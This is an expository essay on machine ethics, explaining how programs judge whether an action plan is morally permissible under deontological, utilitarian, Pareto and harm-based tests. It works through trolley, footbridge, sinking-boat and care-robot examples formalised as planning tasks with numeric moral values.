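# Judging whether a machine's plan is morally permissible

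## What it means to judge a plan

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and moral philosophy that aims to make the conduct of machines meet moral standards. Anderson and Anderson, in *Machine Ethics*, distinguish it from an ethics for people who use machines, which leaves the moral burden with those people. Machine ethics instead gives the machine principles, or a procedure for discovering how to resolve the dilemmas it might meet, so that it can decide responsibly on its own.

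Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) argued in *Why Machine Ethics?* that ordinary product safety is not enough once systems become complex and act by themselves. Hundreds of engineers, often in different companies, build the parts of such a system, and possibly none of them can predict how the whole will behave in a new situation. The system must then be able to assess whether its options are ethically acceptable. One of their examples was a driverless train with five railway workers on one track and a child on the other.

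The field overlaps with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, Vishwanath and Slavkovik distinguish the two mainly by where the standard comes from, since alignment researchers tend to look to human feedback and consensus, while machine ethicists tend to look to moral philosophy.

Some machine ethicists work on automated planning, an older branch of AI in which a program receives a starting situation and a goal and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. Planning researchers had mostly cared whether a plan works and how efficient it is. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019), Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, three computer scientists at the University of Freiburg, asked how a program could tell whether a finished plan is morally permissible.

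### Inputs and a verdict

The program takes four inputs. The first is a planning task, a formal description of the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions with their conditions and effects. The second is a set of moral values, numbers that mark actions and facts as bad (negative), neutral (zero) or good (positive). A fact here is one feature of a situation having one value, such as "the lever is to the left". The third is the plan, a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The fourth is a moral principle stated precisely enough for the program to apply as a test. The program then outputs a verdict of permissible or impermissible.

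Calling a plan permissible means that the principle in use allows it. The verdict doesn't establish that the agent has a duty to carry out the plan, or that the principle is a good one. A program may correctly compute opposite verdicts on the same plan under two different principles. The verdict also depends on the task description. If the person who wrote it forgot to mention that someone is asleep in the building, the program will not take that person into account under any principle.

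In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. Ethical impact agents merely have ethical consequences, like a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into them by their designers, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents have general principles or rules of conduct and apply them to various situations. Full ethical agents, of which normal adult humans are the prime example, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor recommended that researchers try to build explicit agents, because he considered full agents too ambitious a goal and implicit ones too modest.

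A program that judges plans is a narrow sort of explicit ethical agent. It holds a principle and can apply it to one task after another, which a cash machine cannot do. But Moor also wanted such agents to identify the ethically relevant information in a situation, and here a person has usually done this by writing the description and the values. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, object that Moor never defines an agent, so one can argue about whether an autopilot is one. Whether the program is an agent or a calculator matters little for judging plans, where the question is whether its verdict follows from its inputs.

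### The moral ideas behind the tests

Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the family of theories on which the rightness of an act depends on its results. It holds that the right act is the one, of all those open to the agent, that produces the greatest net well-being, counting everybody. Lindner and colleagues apply this to plans by asking whether the agent could have reached a better final state, meaning the complete set of facts that hold when the plan is over. If so, the plan is impermissible, however much good it does. Doing nothing is judged the same way, so it is impermissible whenever something better was available.

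In deontological theories, rules or duties determine whether an act is right or wrong, and some acts are wrong whatever good comes of them. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, divide these theories into those that start from the agent's own obligations, such as a parent's towards a child, and those that start from the rights of the people the act affects. The most famous deontological rule is Immanuel Kant's command to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. Lindner and colleagues program a much simpler version, in which each action has a moral value regardless of its effects, and a plan is permissible if none of its actions has a negative value. The test does not explain why pushing a person is bad and pulling a lever is neutral, so somebody has to decide that beforehand.

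A further idea, not specific to either theory, is that it can matter whether a harm is the means by which the agent reaches the goal or a side effect of reaching it. The doctrine of double effect rests on this distinction. Philosophers usually trace the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who held that killing an attacker can be lawful if the defender aims at staying alive and uses no more force than necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates it with two bomber pilots. One bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale, and so needs them to die. The other bombs a military target, knowing that the same number of civilians nearby will die, though their deaths do not help the plan. Many people condemn only the first pilot.

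Calling a harm a side effect does not excuse it. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, describes merchants who sell cooking oil they know is poisonous. The deaths are not part of the merchants' plan, but the merchants are still murderers. The distinction between means and side effects is useful for a program because it depends on what would have happened without the harm. A harm is a means if the agent would not have reached the goal without it, and a side effect otherwise.

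### The switch and the footbridge

Two short stories have become the standard tests of these ideas. Both are based on a case Foot invented, in which the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between a track with five workmen on it and a track with one. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the two stories the form most people now know.

In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. A bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person who cannot escape either. In the footbridge case, the trolley is again heading for five trapped people, but the bystander is on a bridge over the track, next to a man heavy enough to stop the trolley. The only way to save the five is to push him off the bridge in front of it, which will kill him.

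The choice in both cases is between one death and five, so a utilitarian who counts only deaths treats them alike and would pull the lever and push the man rather than stand by. Most people judge them differently. Thomson thought that the bystander may pull the lever, and reported that everyone who heard the footbridge case said that pushing the man would be wrong. A deontologist can mark the difference by classing the push as bad in itself and the pull as neutral. The distinction between means and side effects also marks it, and Thomson shows how by supposing that the one person vanishes just before the bystander acts. At the switch, the bystander can still save the five by sending the trolley down the empty side track. On the bridge, nothing is left to stop the trolley.

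Thomson did not think this explained the difference. Suppose the side track loops back to the main one, so that a diverted trolley would come back and hit the five if the one person's body did not stop it. The bystander now needs that person, as on the bridge. Thomson found it hard to believe that an extra stretch of track could make a major moral difference, and held that pulling the lever was still permissible. On Thomson's account, the bystander at the switch makes an existing threat fall on fewer people, by means that do not themselves infringe anyone's rights, whereas shoving a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt. A program given a description of only deaths, levers and trolleys could not apply that explanation unless someone added rights to the description.

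On Foot's original answer, a small change in the story can change what a person ought to do. Foot held that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The tram driver will kill somebody either way, and so should kill as few as possible. This works for the driver, but Thomson's bystander kills nobody by doing nothing and only lets five die, so on Foot's view the bystander apparently ought to leave the lever alone.

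The verdict on the switch is also disputed. In 2008 Thomson reversed the earlier judgement and argued that the bystander should not divert the trolley. Some philosophers think that people who approve of pulling the lever have not reflected enough, while others draw no conclusions from such artificial cases. So a test that permits the pull and forbids the push matches a common intuition, which has some value, but there is no agreed correct answer to check it against. The stories are more useful for showing what a principle commits its user to, and Lindner and colleagues wrote both out as formal planning tasks for that purpose.

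### Why one action at a time is not enough

Moral philosophers mostly state their principles for single acts, such as pulling a lever or telling a lie. Trolley problems suit this because each contains one decision and one action. Machine ethicists adopted both the principles and the focus on single acts. For example, Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Nebel introduced HERA, a software library for robots, in 2017. According to the abstracts in *Felix Lindner Publications*, Lindner's annotated list of papers, HERA assesses whether actions are permissible under several principles, including utilitarianism and double effect, and a robot named IMMANUEL used it to explain ethical decisions to people. Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, a student project at Freiburg, starts from the problem that such principles generally cover the consequences of one action at a time, while robots need plans made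 of many actions.

Suppose a maintenance robot in a block of flats has to replace a leaking gas valve, and must turn off the heating before it can start. Warm flats count 2 and cold flats −2, a sound valve 10 and a leaking one −10. The building starts at −8. Turning off the heating takes it to −12, replacing the valve brings it to 8, and turning the heating back on brings it to 12. A program that judges each action by the situation it immediately produces will reject the first step, because doing nothing scores higher, and the gas will keep leaking. A program that judges the plan as a whole will accept it, because 12 is well above −8. The core of Lindner and colleagues' argument is that a utilitarian who judged every action in isolation could never accept a temporary loss, even one that a much larger gain requires.

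A utilitarian might fairly object that this is a caricature, since the consequences of turning off the heating include everything it makes possible, including the repair. But then the program can value the first step only if it knows which steps come next. If a robot turns off the heating and leaves without making the repair, the same action does harm. Because the action's score depends on the rest of the plan, someone who defends judging single actions in this way is in fact judging plans.

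It can also be hard to identify which actions in a plan cause a harm. Suppose a care robot gives a patient lethal doses of two drugs at the same moment, one of them through a drip. Without either drug, the patient would still have died from the other. A check that removes one action at a time therefore finds no cause of death, so the check must also consider removing both together. Lindner and colleagues note that earlier formal work on double effect overlooked this problem. They note that it also overlooked that different actions in a plan can serve different parts of its goal, which affects whether a harm counts as a means.

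The simplified form of deontology used in programs is least affected by these problems. Its only test is whether an action is bad in itself, so checking a plan one step at a time misses nothing.

Judging a plan by its final state can miss harm that happens along the way. In the example, the residents' cold afternoon isn't counted because the heating is back on by the end. Lindner and colleagues leave it to whoever writes the description to add a fact that records the harm and stays true to the end. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (2023) instead expresses values as formulas of linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what is always or eventually true, so a value can concern the course of a plan as well as its end. Its agents compare plans against a ranked set of values instead of passing or failing a single plan.

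### Three approaches

The plan-judging approach applies a test to a whole plan, given the described task. The two main alternatives are rule-based and learning-based. In the rule-based approach, a program checks each action against a list of prohibitions and obligations as the action comes up. Zhong and colleagues list rule-based systems that follow the laws of war, the rules of the air and the British Highway Code. In the learning-based approach, a system learns moral judgements, or the rules behind them, from examples, feedback or rewards. One example is Delphi, a model that predicts the moral judgements of people in the United States.

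In the footbridge case, a rule-based robot whose list includes "never push a person" rejects the push without working out where the trolley is going. A learning-based system gives whatever answer its training has made likely, probably close to what the people behind its examples would have said. A plan-judging program returns a verdict only after working out what happens if the man falls and, depending on the principle, what happens if he does not fall or if his death is removed from the chain of events.

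Surveys usually divide the field differently. In *Artificial morality* (2005), Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach distinguished top-down approaches, which begin with a moral theory, from bottom-up approaches, in which the machine learns, and from hybrids of the two. Tolmeijer and colleagues built on that division in their review of 48 ethical machines. Zhong and colleagues still use it, and count both predefined rules and the evaluation of consequences as top-down. The division has been useful, and Vishwanath and Slavkovik repeat two familiar complaints that go with it, that rules cannot cover every scenario and that nobody controls what a learning machine ends up learning.

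But "top-down" describes where the moral standard comes from, not what the machine has to know to apply it. A rule checker can often manage with the action and the present situation. A plan judge needs the goal, the effects of every step and, for some principles, everything else the agent could have done. Its verdicts therefore take longer to compute and depend much more on the description. A rule list fails on cases that nobody foresaw, while a plan judge can handle a new case and still approve a disastrous plan because the description left out a second person on the side track. The distinction matters when choosing between the two methods or finding out why one of them went wrong.

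The line between judging plans and other approaches is not always clear. The deontological test on plans amounts to a list of forbidden actions, and applying a rule that forbids an action "if it would cause harm" requires predicting outcomes, as judging a plan does. A system can also combine learning with an explicit test by having a trained model write the description or the rules and letting the test make the judgment. Zhong and colleagues concede that sorting systems into such categories is somewhat subjective.

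## Describing the task and putting values on it

Before a program can judge a plan, someone has to describe the task in a form the program can compute with. Lindner and colleagues start from SAS+, a standard notation in automated planning, and add conditional effects, events that happen by themselves, and moral values. They also published their approach as a journal article in 2020.

### The parts of a planning task

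A task description starts with variables, each with a fixed list of possible values. In a 2018 workshop version of their paper, Lindner and colleagues use the example of a robot that serves tea to Bob and Alice. The task has four true-or-false variables: whether Bob wants tea, whether Alice wants tea, whether Bob has tea and whether Alice has tea. A variable paired with one of its values, such as "Bob has tea", is a fact. A state gives a value to every variable, so this task has sixteen possible states. In the starting state all four variables are false.

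The goal lists only the facts the agent is trying to bring about, here that Bob has tea and that Alice has tea. Any state that contains both facts satisfies the goal, whatever else is true in it.

An action may have a precondition, which must hold before the agent can carry it out, and it has effects, which are the facts it makes true. Announcing tea has no precondition and makes both people want tea. The precondition of serving Bob is that he wants tea, and the effect is that he has some. Serving Alice works the same way. Facts outside an action's effects stay the same. The robot can reach the goal by announcing tea, serving Bob and then serving Alice. If it tries to serve Bob before announcing tea, the precondition does not hold, so the sequence is not a plan.

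An effect can also have a condition of its own. Pressing a light switch turns the light on if it was off, and off if it was on, so it is one action with two conditional effects. Two effects of an action may give the same variable different values only if their conditions can never both be true.

Timed events, such as a trolley moving on, have effects just as actions do, but they happen at fixed moments whatever the agent does. The agent can only change the facts on which their effects depend. In each step the program applies the agent's action first, then any timed event that is due. If the plan ends before the last timed event, the program fills the remaining steps with an empty action, which has no precondition and no effects. Because the empty action is always available, the program can examine doing nothing in the same way as any other course of action.

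### Values on actions and facts

Lindner and colleagues give a number to every fact and to every action open to the agent. Timed events get no number. They allow any real number, not only −1, 0 and 1, because a utilitarian test has to compare degrees of good and bad. The value of a state is the sum of the values of its facts:

u(s) = the sum of u(f) over all facts f that are true in state s

This sum does not include the values of the actions, which matter only to principles that depend on the kind of act the agent performs. An action can therefore be neutral even if it leads to a death, or bad even if its effects are harmless. Lindner and colleagues allow this on purpose, to suit the deontological test. A modeller who wants an action's value to match the values of its effects has to set it that way.

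When a program adds up the values of separate facts, each fact always counts the same, but how much a fact matters to people often depends on what else is true. For example, people need to be able to see at home in the evening, but not at night when they are asleep. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to argue that a program should switch to different values when the context changes, so that poor visibility counts −10 in the evening and 0 at night. In a planning task, the modeller could instead add a variable for the combination, such as "someone is awake in the dark". Either way, the modeller has to notice that the combination matters.

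### The switch case in full

The switch case needs four variables, which record whether the trolley is at its starting point, on the left track or on the right track, whether the lever points left or right, whether the one man is alive or dead, and whether the five men are alive or dead. The five share a single variable, so in this model they live or die together. Initially, the trolley is at its starting point, the lever points right, toward the track where the five are, and everybody is alive. The goal is that the five are alive.

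The bystander has one action besides doing nothing. Pulling the lever has no precondition, and it moves the lever to whichever side it was not on. The trolley's advance is a timed event that happens at moments 1 and 2, with four conditional effects:

- If the trolley is at the start and the lever points right, it moves to the right track.
- If the trolley is at the start and the lever points left, it moves to the left track.
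- If the trolley is on the right track, the five men die.
- If the trolley is on the left track, the one man dies.

The program checks all four conditions before it changes anything, so the trolley needs one moment to reach a track and another to hit whoever is on it. Lindner and colleagues value the one man's survival at 1 and his death at −1, and the survival of the five at 5 and their death at −5. They value everything else at 0, including pulling the lever and the positions of the lever and the trolley.

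| Moment | The bystander pulls the lever | The bystander does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The lever moves to the left | The lever stays on the right |
| 1 | The trolley enters the left track | The trolley enters the right track |
| 2 | The one man dies | The five men die |
| Value of the final state | −1 + 5 = 4 | 1 − 5 = −4 |

The order of events matters. If the bystander waits one step and then pulls the lever, the trolley is already on the right-hand track. The lever moves but the five still die, and the final state is worth −4.

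The goal covers only the five, so doing nothing does not reach it and is strictly speaking not a plan, although Lindner and colleagues judge it anyway. The modeller also counts each person twice, once as a possible death and once as a possible survival. Counting only deaths, and so valuing survival at zero, would give −1 and −5 and leave the ranking unchanged, but it would reverse the double-effect verdict on the pull.

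### The footbridge case in full

The footbridge case needs only two variables. The heavy man is either on the bridge or dead on the track, and the five are either alive or dead. At the start the man is on the bridge and the five are alive. The goal is again that the five are alive.

Pushing requires the man to be on the bridge and leaves him dead on the track. The trolley advances once, at moment 1, and if the man is still on the bridge, the five die. The values are 1 for the man on the bridge, −1 for the man dead on the track, 5 for the five alive and −5 for the five dead. Pushing itself has a value of −1.

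As in the switch case, the final state is worth −1 + 5 = 4 if the bystander acts and 1 − 5 = −4 if not. The push itself also has a value of −1, but this does not lower the total, because only facts count towards it. Any difference in the verdicts must therefore come from the value of the act or from how the man's death is connected to the rescue.

Whether the man's death counts as a means depends on a small decision by the modeller. If a single fact, "dead on the track", covers both his position and his death, a program that removes this fact to test whether the harm was a means also removes the body that stops the trolley. The five then die, so the harm counts as a means. Suppose the modeller instead uses one variable for whether the man is on the bridge or the track and another for whether he is alive. The push changes both, and the trolley stops for anyone on the track, alive or dead.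 The program can now remove the death and leave the man where he is. The trolley still stops, the five survive, and the death counts as a side effect.

The bystander could truthfully say that the plan needed only the man's weight, which would make his death a side effect. That sounds absurd, and someone could reply that no one can be hit by a trolley and live. Lindner and colleagues represent the collision and the death as a single fact, which is probably how most people see them. But the formalism does not require this, and a modeller who split the fact with no moral purpose in mind would get a different answer from any test that depends on means.

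### Causal agency models

The HERA software library for robots uses a different format, called a causal agency model in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017). The model has no moments, every variable is either true or false, and each option open to the agent is a single action rather than a sequence.

A model contains action variables and consequence variables. Each consequence has a structural equation, a formula that determines whether it happens, given the actions and other consequences. No consequence may depend on itself, even indirectly, so the program can work out the consequences that depend only on the action, then the ones that depend on those, and so on. The modeller gives values to actions, consequences and the absence of consequences, so a death that does not happen can count as good. The modeller also lists what the agent intends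 by each action.

The switch case becomes very short:

- The one man dies := the bystander pulls
- The five die := the bystander does not pull

The values are the same as before, and the totals are again 4 and −4. The bystander who pulls intends to pull and intends that the five do not die.

Refraining is also an action variable, but the format's rules keep it out of both equations, so refraining never causes anything. If the bystander stands still, the five die, but the program will not find that the bystander caused their deaths. Lindner and Möllney (2019), in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, explain that the models use this rule to distinguish causing something from letting it happen. Many philosophers doubt that this distinction carries much moral weight. A utilitarian test only adds up values, so it ignores the distinction, but any test based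 on what the agent caused inherits the distinction from the format.

### Deaths that would happen anyway

In one HERA example, a boat is about to sink because it is too heavy. If the crew throws the biggest person overboard, the other three survive; otherwise, all four drown.

It is tempting to copy the switch case, with one death if the crew acts and three if it does not. Lindner and colleagues point out that this would be incorrect, because the biggest person dies in both cases. They use three consequences:

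- The boat sinks := the crew does not throw the person
- The biggest person dies := the crew throws the person, or the boat sinks
- The other three die := the boat sinks

If saving the biggest person is worth 1 and their death −1, and saving the others together is worth 3 and their deaths −3, then throwing the biggest person is worth −1 + 3 = 2 and refraining is worth −1 − 3 = −4. In the copied model, refraining would have been worth 1 − 3 = −2, because that model includes the value of saving the biggest person, who in fact drowns.

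The mistake would also change the verdict of one of HERA's tests, the Pareto principle, which rejects an option if another is better in some respect and worse in none. In the correct model, throwing the person is better for the three and no worse for the biggest person, so refraining is impermissible. In the copied model, each option is better for somebody, so both are permissible.

HERA treats an action as the cause of a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. In the correct model, the boat sinks and the person dies even without the throw, so by this test the crew did not cause the death, a result some readers will dislike. The same result can occur in a planning task if a timed event sinks the boat, since "the biggest person is dead" is then in the final state whatever the crew does.

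Someone may think it matters that the crew kills the person now, even though the person would otherwise drown a little later. The modeller can represent that view by adding a consequence, "the crew kills the biggest person", that is true exactly when the crew throws the person overboard. The throw does cause this consequence, so a test that forbids causing harm will reject the throw. Both models are accurate about what happens on the boat. They differ in whether being killed and drowning count as the same harm, which is a moral question.

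### Where the badness of a lie belongs

In another HERA example, a care robot is supposed to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise. He is unmotivated, so the robot falsely tells him that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails. The equations form a causal chain from the lie to a false belief, then to motivation, exercise and health. Health is worth 5 and ill health −5.

The modeller also has to record that there is something wrong with lying, and there are two obvious places to do so. Some consequentialists think that lying is wrong because false beliefs are bad, in which case the false belief gets −1 and the lie itself 0. A deontologist would put the −1 on the lie. The difference looks like bookkeeping, but it reverses the result of two simple tests:

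| Where the −1 goes | Test that looks only at the act | Test that forbids causing any bad consequence | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the lie | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| On the false belief | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |

The principle of double effect forbids the lie in both versions. If the lie is bad, the robot has performed a bad act, and if the false belief is bad, the robot has used something bad as a means to something good. The utilitarian test permits the lie either way.

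The list of intentions is just as open to argument. Lindner and colleagues write that health is the only consequence the robot intends. But the robot lies so that Mr Smith will believe the lie, and a modeller could reasonably list his false belief as intended too.

Such lists are hard to write in practice. Dennis and colleagues worked with a later HERA format in which the user states the goals of each action, and found that users could not easily do this because it takes a strong grasp of the causal links in the model. They changed the procedure so that the user names goals for the system as a whole. The program then counts a consequence as a goal of an action if it is one of those goals and the action causes it. This is closer to the planning format, which has a goal but no separate intentions.

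### Harm that is later put right

The robot that switches off the heating to replace a gas valve causes harm that it later repairs. Lindner and colleagues' remedy is to record the harm as a fact that stays true to the end. Here that takes one more variable in the description, "the residents have been cold", which is false at the start. Switching off the heating makes it true, and no action or event makes it false again. If the modeller values it at −3, the whole plan is worth 12 − 3 = 9. Doing nothing is worth −8, so a utilitarian test still permits the repair. It would stop permitting the repair only if the harm of the cold afternoon counted for more than 20, twice the value of a sound valve.

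The extra variable affects a test that forbids causing harm quite differently. In Lindner and colleagues' version, a plan fails if the final state contains a bad fact that would be absent if the agent had left out some of its actions. Without the extra variable, there are no bad facts, since the flats are warm and the valve is sound. With it, the final state includes the fact that the residents have been cold, which they would not have been if the robot had left the heating on. That one fact makes the plan impermissible, even if the fact's value is only −0.1.

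It is not obvious whether a plan should be allowed to cause harm that it later heals. In 1994, Weld and Etzioni proposed rules against harm for planning programs, and one version forbids causing harm even if the agent heals it later. Lindner and colleagues' test allows such harm, but they present the harm fact as a way to get the stricter behaviour where someone wants it. A cold afternoon probably should not block the repair of a gas leak, but if a robot broke a patient's arm for convenience and set it again perfectly, most people would want the break to count.

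The trick is also crude. A true-or-false variable has the same value after one cold hour as after three cold days, and a second cold spell doesn't change it. The modeller can use a variable with more values, such as "none", "hours" and "days", but then has to assign a number to each.

### How much the describer decides

The main objection to this approach is that the person who writes the description has already made many of the moral judgments. The deontological test rejects the push from the footbridge only because somebody gave it a value of −1. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) similarly objects to using dilemmas as benchmarks in machine learning, because asking a system to minimise unethical outcomes presupposes that we already know which outcomes are unethical. In a planning task, the table of moral values records that supposed knowledge.

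Lindner and Möllney discuss a switch case with one person on each track. They note that their deontological test permits pulling the lever, while many textbooks claim that deontology forbids it. They could reproduce the textbook verdict by giving the pull a negative value, which they write would be justified if the modeller believes that pulling the lever and causing the death are the same thing. They conclude that a moral judgement depends on how someone conceives of the situation as well as on the principle.

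Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), researchers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, built a program for judging decisions and then listed, in *Embedded ethics*, the places where the designer's opinions had entered it. No list of facts can be complete, so the designer selects the ones that seem to matter. Even facts from sensors depend on which sensors people chose and how they calibrated them. Whether an act is good or bad can also depend on context, and they mention that people may judge reporting a criminal very differently from reporting someone in 1945.

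They also tried to avoid relying on exact numbers, which are one source of arbitrariness. Their program uses preferences instead, such as preferring five people alive to one, and it can answer "undetermined" when it cannot compare two outcomes. In their test case, a military drone is on its way to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory when the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can block the missile, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory exposed, or it can carry on and destroy the launcher, in which case civilians come to harm.

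Without a way of comparing people with goods, the utilitarian test cannot decide. When Bonnemains and colleagues added a preference for people over goods, the test favored blocking the missile. But because the preference ignores amounts, the slightest harm to a person outweighs any quantity of goods, which they admit could lead to questionable conclusions. Under double effect, the verdict on destroying the launcher depended on a technical choice about how to compare sets of facts. Destroying it was permissible if each bad fact only had to be proportionate to some good fact, but not if every good fact needed a bad fact proportionate to it.

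Blocking the missile failed the double-effect test because the drone's destruction was marked as bad and was also the means of saving the civilians. Bonnemains and colleagues take this as a sign that the doctrine forbids self-sacrifice. But the drone is a machine, and if they had marked its loss as neutral, the decision would have passed. So using preferences instead of numbers avoids false precision, but the designer's choices still influence the result.

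The values can depend on opinions about family life. Dennis and colleagues tested a smart-home program that may turn on a games console to keep noisy children quiet. The program uses a version of Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, so the modeller has to state who benefits from each consequence. They assumed that children benefit when a parent wraps Christmas presents but not when a parent watches television. The program therefore turned on the console so that a parent could wrap presents, but not so that a parent could watch television. They accept in a footnote that this assumption is debatable.

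The principle still affects the verdict, because two principles can disagree about the same description. Modellers also can't easily tailor a description to one case, because their numbers apply to every plan for the task, including plans nobody has thought of yet. But the objection is right that a verdict gives little evidence about what the principle implies unless one knows how the description was made.

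The usual reply is that the choices are at least written down. Bonnemains and colleagues think the real benefit of formalising ethics is that it shows exactly where the subjective judgements are. Someone who disagrees with the verdict on Mr Smith's robot can change the −1 assigned to the false belief and run the test again. That is much harder with a person's intuition or with a system that has learned its judgements from examples. Dennis and colleagues add that transparent descriptions make it harder to develop deliberately unethical systems, although they acknowledge that the same techniques could encode unethical values just as well. They also ask who gets to supply the values and who is left out of the consultation, questions that writing the values down does not settle.

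The reply assumes that somebody reads the description. Reading it takes some expertise, and is still necessary when a language model drafts the material, as in *Principles2Plan* (2025), where users review the generated rules and code. Readers can spot and dispute a questionable number more easily than they can notice a missing fact, because nothing in the file shows that the fact was left out.

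## Testing a plan by its acts, its outcome and the harm it causes

The same moral values can support opposite verdicts, because each test uses them differently. Five tests give five different patterns on the two trolley cases:

| Test | Pull the lever | Leave the lever alone | Push the man | Leave the man alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
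| Utilitarian | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Pareto | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Do-no-harm | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Asimovian | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |

Lindner and colleagues define all of these tests for whole plans except the Pareto test, which comes from HERA. The agent in HERA makes a single choice, but the test fits the trolley cases because each contains only one decision.

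### Judging only the acts

Write a plan π as a sequence of actions a₀, …, aₙ₋₁. The deontological test is then:

π is permissible if and only if u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every action aᵢ in π

Pulling the lever has value 0 and passes, while pushing the man has value −1 and fails. Doing nothing passes in both cases, because Lindner and colleagues count it as a neutral act.

An advantage of this test is that a good outcome cannot make a bad act permissible. If a modeller gives torture a negative value, no plan that includes torture will pass, however many lives it saves, and anyone can confirm this from the plan without predicting anything. But the size of the negative value makes no difference, so a white lie valued at −0.1 rules out a plan just as a murder valued at −1,000 does.

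The test also doesn't account for the combined effects of actions. If a cleaning robot pours bleach into a bucket and then adds vinegar, the mixture releases a poisonous gas, but the plan passes because each action is neutral on its own. If the modeller gives adding vinegar a negative value, the robot is never permitted to add vinegar, because an action has the same value in every situation. The modeller can avoid this by writing two actions with different preconditions, so that adding vinegar to an empty bucket has a value of 0 and adding it to bleach has a value of −1.

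The same device can represent a dispute about lying. In 1796 the political writer Benjamin Constant argued that people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, and that a murderer looking for his victim has no such right. A model of this view would include lying to a murderer as a separate, neutral action. Kant replied that the duty to be truthful has no exceptions, so a model of his view needs only one action, lying, with a negative value.

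Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, programmed both positions and applied them to Sartre's story *The Wall*. In the story, interrogators in the Spanish Civil War press a prisoner, Pablo, to reveal where his comrade is hiding. The programmed version of Constant's principle permits Pablo to lie. The version of Kant's position has two absolute duties, to be honest and not to enable a murder, which together forbid every answer Pablo could give if he cannot stay silent.

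In *Bounded Morality* (2026), "moral infeasibility" means that no option is permitted, and the risk of it grows as a description takes in more people and longer periods. Lindner and colleagues' deontological test always permits doing nothing, so the agent always has a permitted option, but it may have no permitted way to reach its goal. On the footbridge, for example, the only plan that saves the five includes the push.

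### Judging only the outcome

The utilitarian test compares the final state of the plan, sₙ, with the other states the agent could have brought about:

π is permissible if and only if u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every reachable state s′

At the start of the switch case everyone is alive, so that state is worth 1 + 5 = 6. If it counted as a reachable state, every course of action would fail, including the pull, which ends at 4. Lindner and colleagues avoid this by comparing only final states, after the trolley has run its course. In both trolley cases, every course of action then ends at 4 or −4, so the pull and the push are permissible and doing nothing is not.

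The other states in the comparison do not have to satisfy the goal. Suppose the bystander's goal were to save the one man on the side track. Doing nothing would achieve it, but that plan would still fail the test, because pulling the lever leads to a better state. This is a strength of the test, since an agent cannot justify a plan as the best way to reach a bad goal.

It also makes the test very demanding. Suppose the maintenance robot that repairs the gas valve could also sweep the stairs, and clean stairs are worth 1. Repairing the valve and turning the heating back on leads to a state worth 12, or 13 if the robot also sweeps. A robot that stops the gas leak but doesn't sweep the stairs therefore acts impermissibly. The test has no category for good deeds beyond what morality requires, which is how most people would see the sweeping.

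*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), citing Foot, repeats a more familiar complaint that consequentialism justifies troubling acts whenever the results are good enough. The push is the obvious example. A utilitarian can reply that the intuition against pushing is mistaken, and that a test that agreed with every intuition could not correct any of them. But this reply is only as strong as the argument that only the outcome matters.

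*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) gives a weaker version of the utilitarian principle, on which an agent must rationally believe that its action creates at least as much utility as any *ethical* action available. Maximising utility is then an extra condition on top of other duties. If the deontological test decides which options count as ethical, it excludes the push on the bridge, and doing nothing is permissible as the best option left. At the switch, the test excludes neither option, and only pulling the lever is permissible because it creates more utility. This combination forbids the push, as most people would, but it also forbids the bystander to leave the lever alone, which many people would allow.

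Even when the options are restricted, adding up harms can require killing one person to avoid injuring many. Suppose an injury counts −1 and a death −10. The test then permits either injuring ten people or killing one, because the totals are equal. If the choice is between injuring eleven people and killing one, the test requires the killing. Counting death as worse only raises the number of injuries needed, because enough small harms will exceed any finite total.

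A modeller can prevent this within a single task because a task contains a limited number of facts. If at most thirty people could be injured, a death valued at −31 outweighs all their injuries together. But then thirty crippling injuries always count for less than one death, and that value has to change if someone adds a thirty-first person to the description.

Harms can be combined in ways other than adding them up. In a much milder setting, Lindner asked in 2016 whether a robot should intrude on one person's personal space to avoid intruding on several people's, and proposed four ways of combining the harms. When a planning task assigns values to single facts, the harms can only be added.

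### Comparing outcomes without adding them

The Pareto test avoids the sum by comparing options one consequence at a time. Let G(w) be the set of good consequences of an option w, and B(w) the set of its bad ones. In HERA, Lindner and colleagues use a definition that amounts to this:

w dominates w′ if and only if G(w′) ⊆ G(w) and B(w) ⊆ B(w′), and at least one of these pairs of sets is not identical

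w is permissible if and only if no other option dominates it

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". So one option dominates another if it keeps everything good about the other, adds nothing bad, and is better in at least one way.

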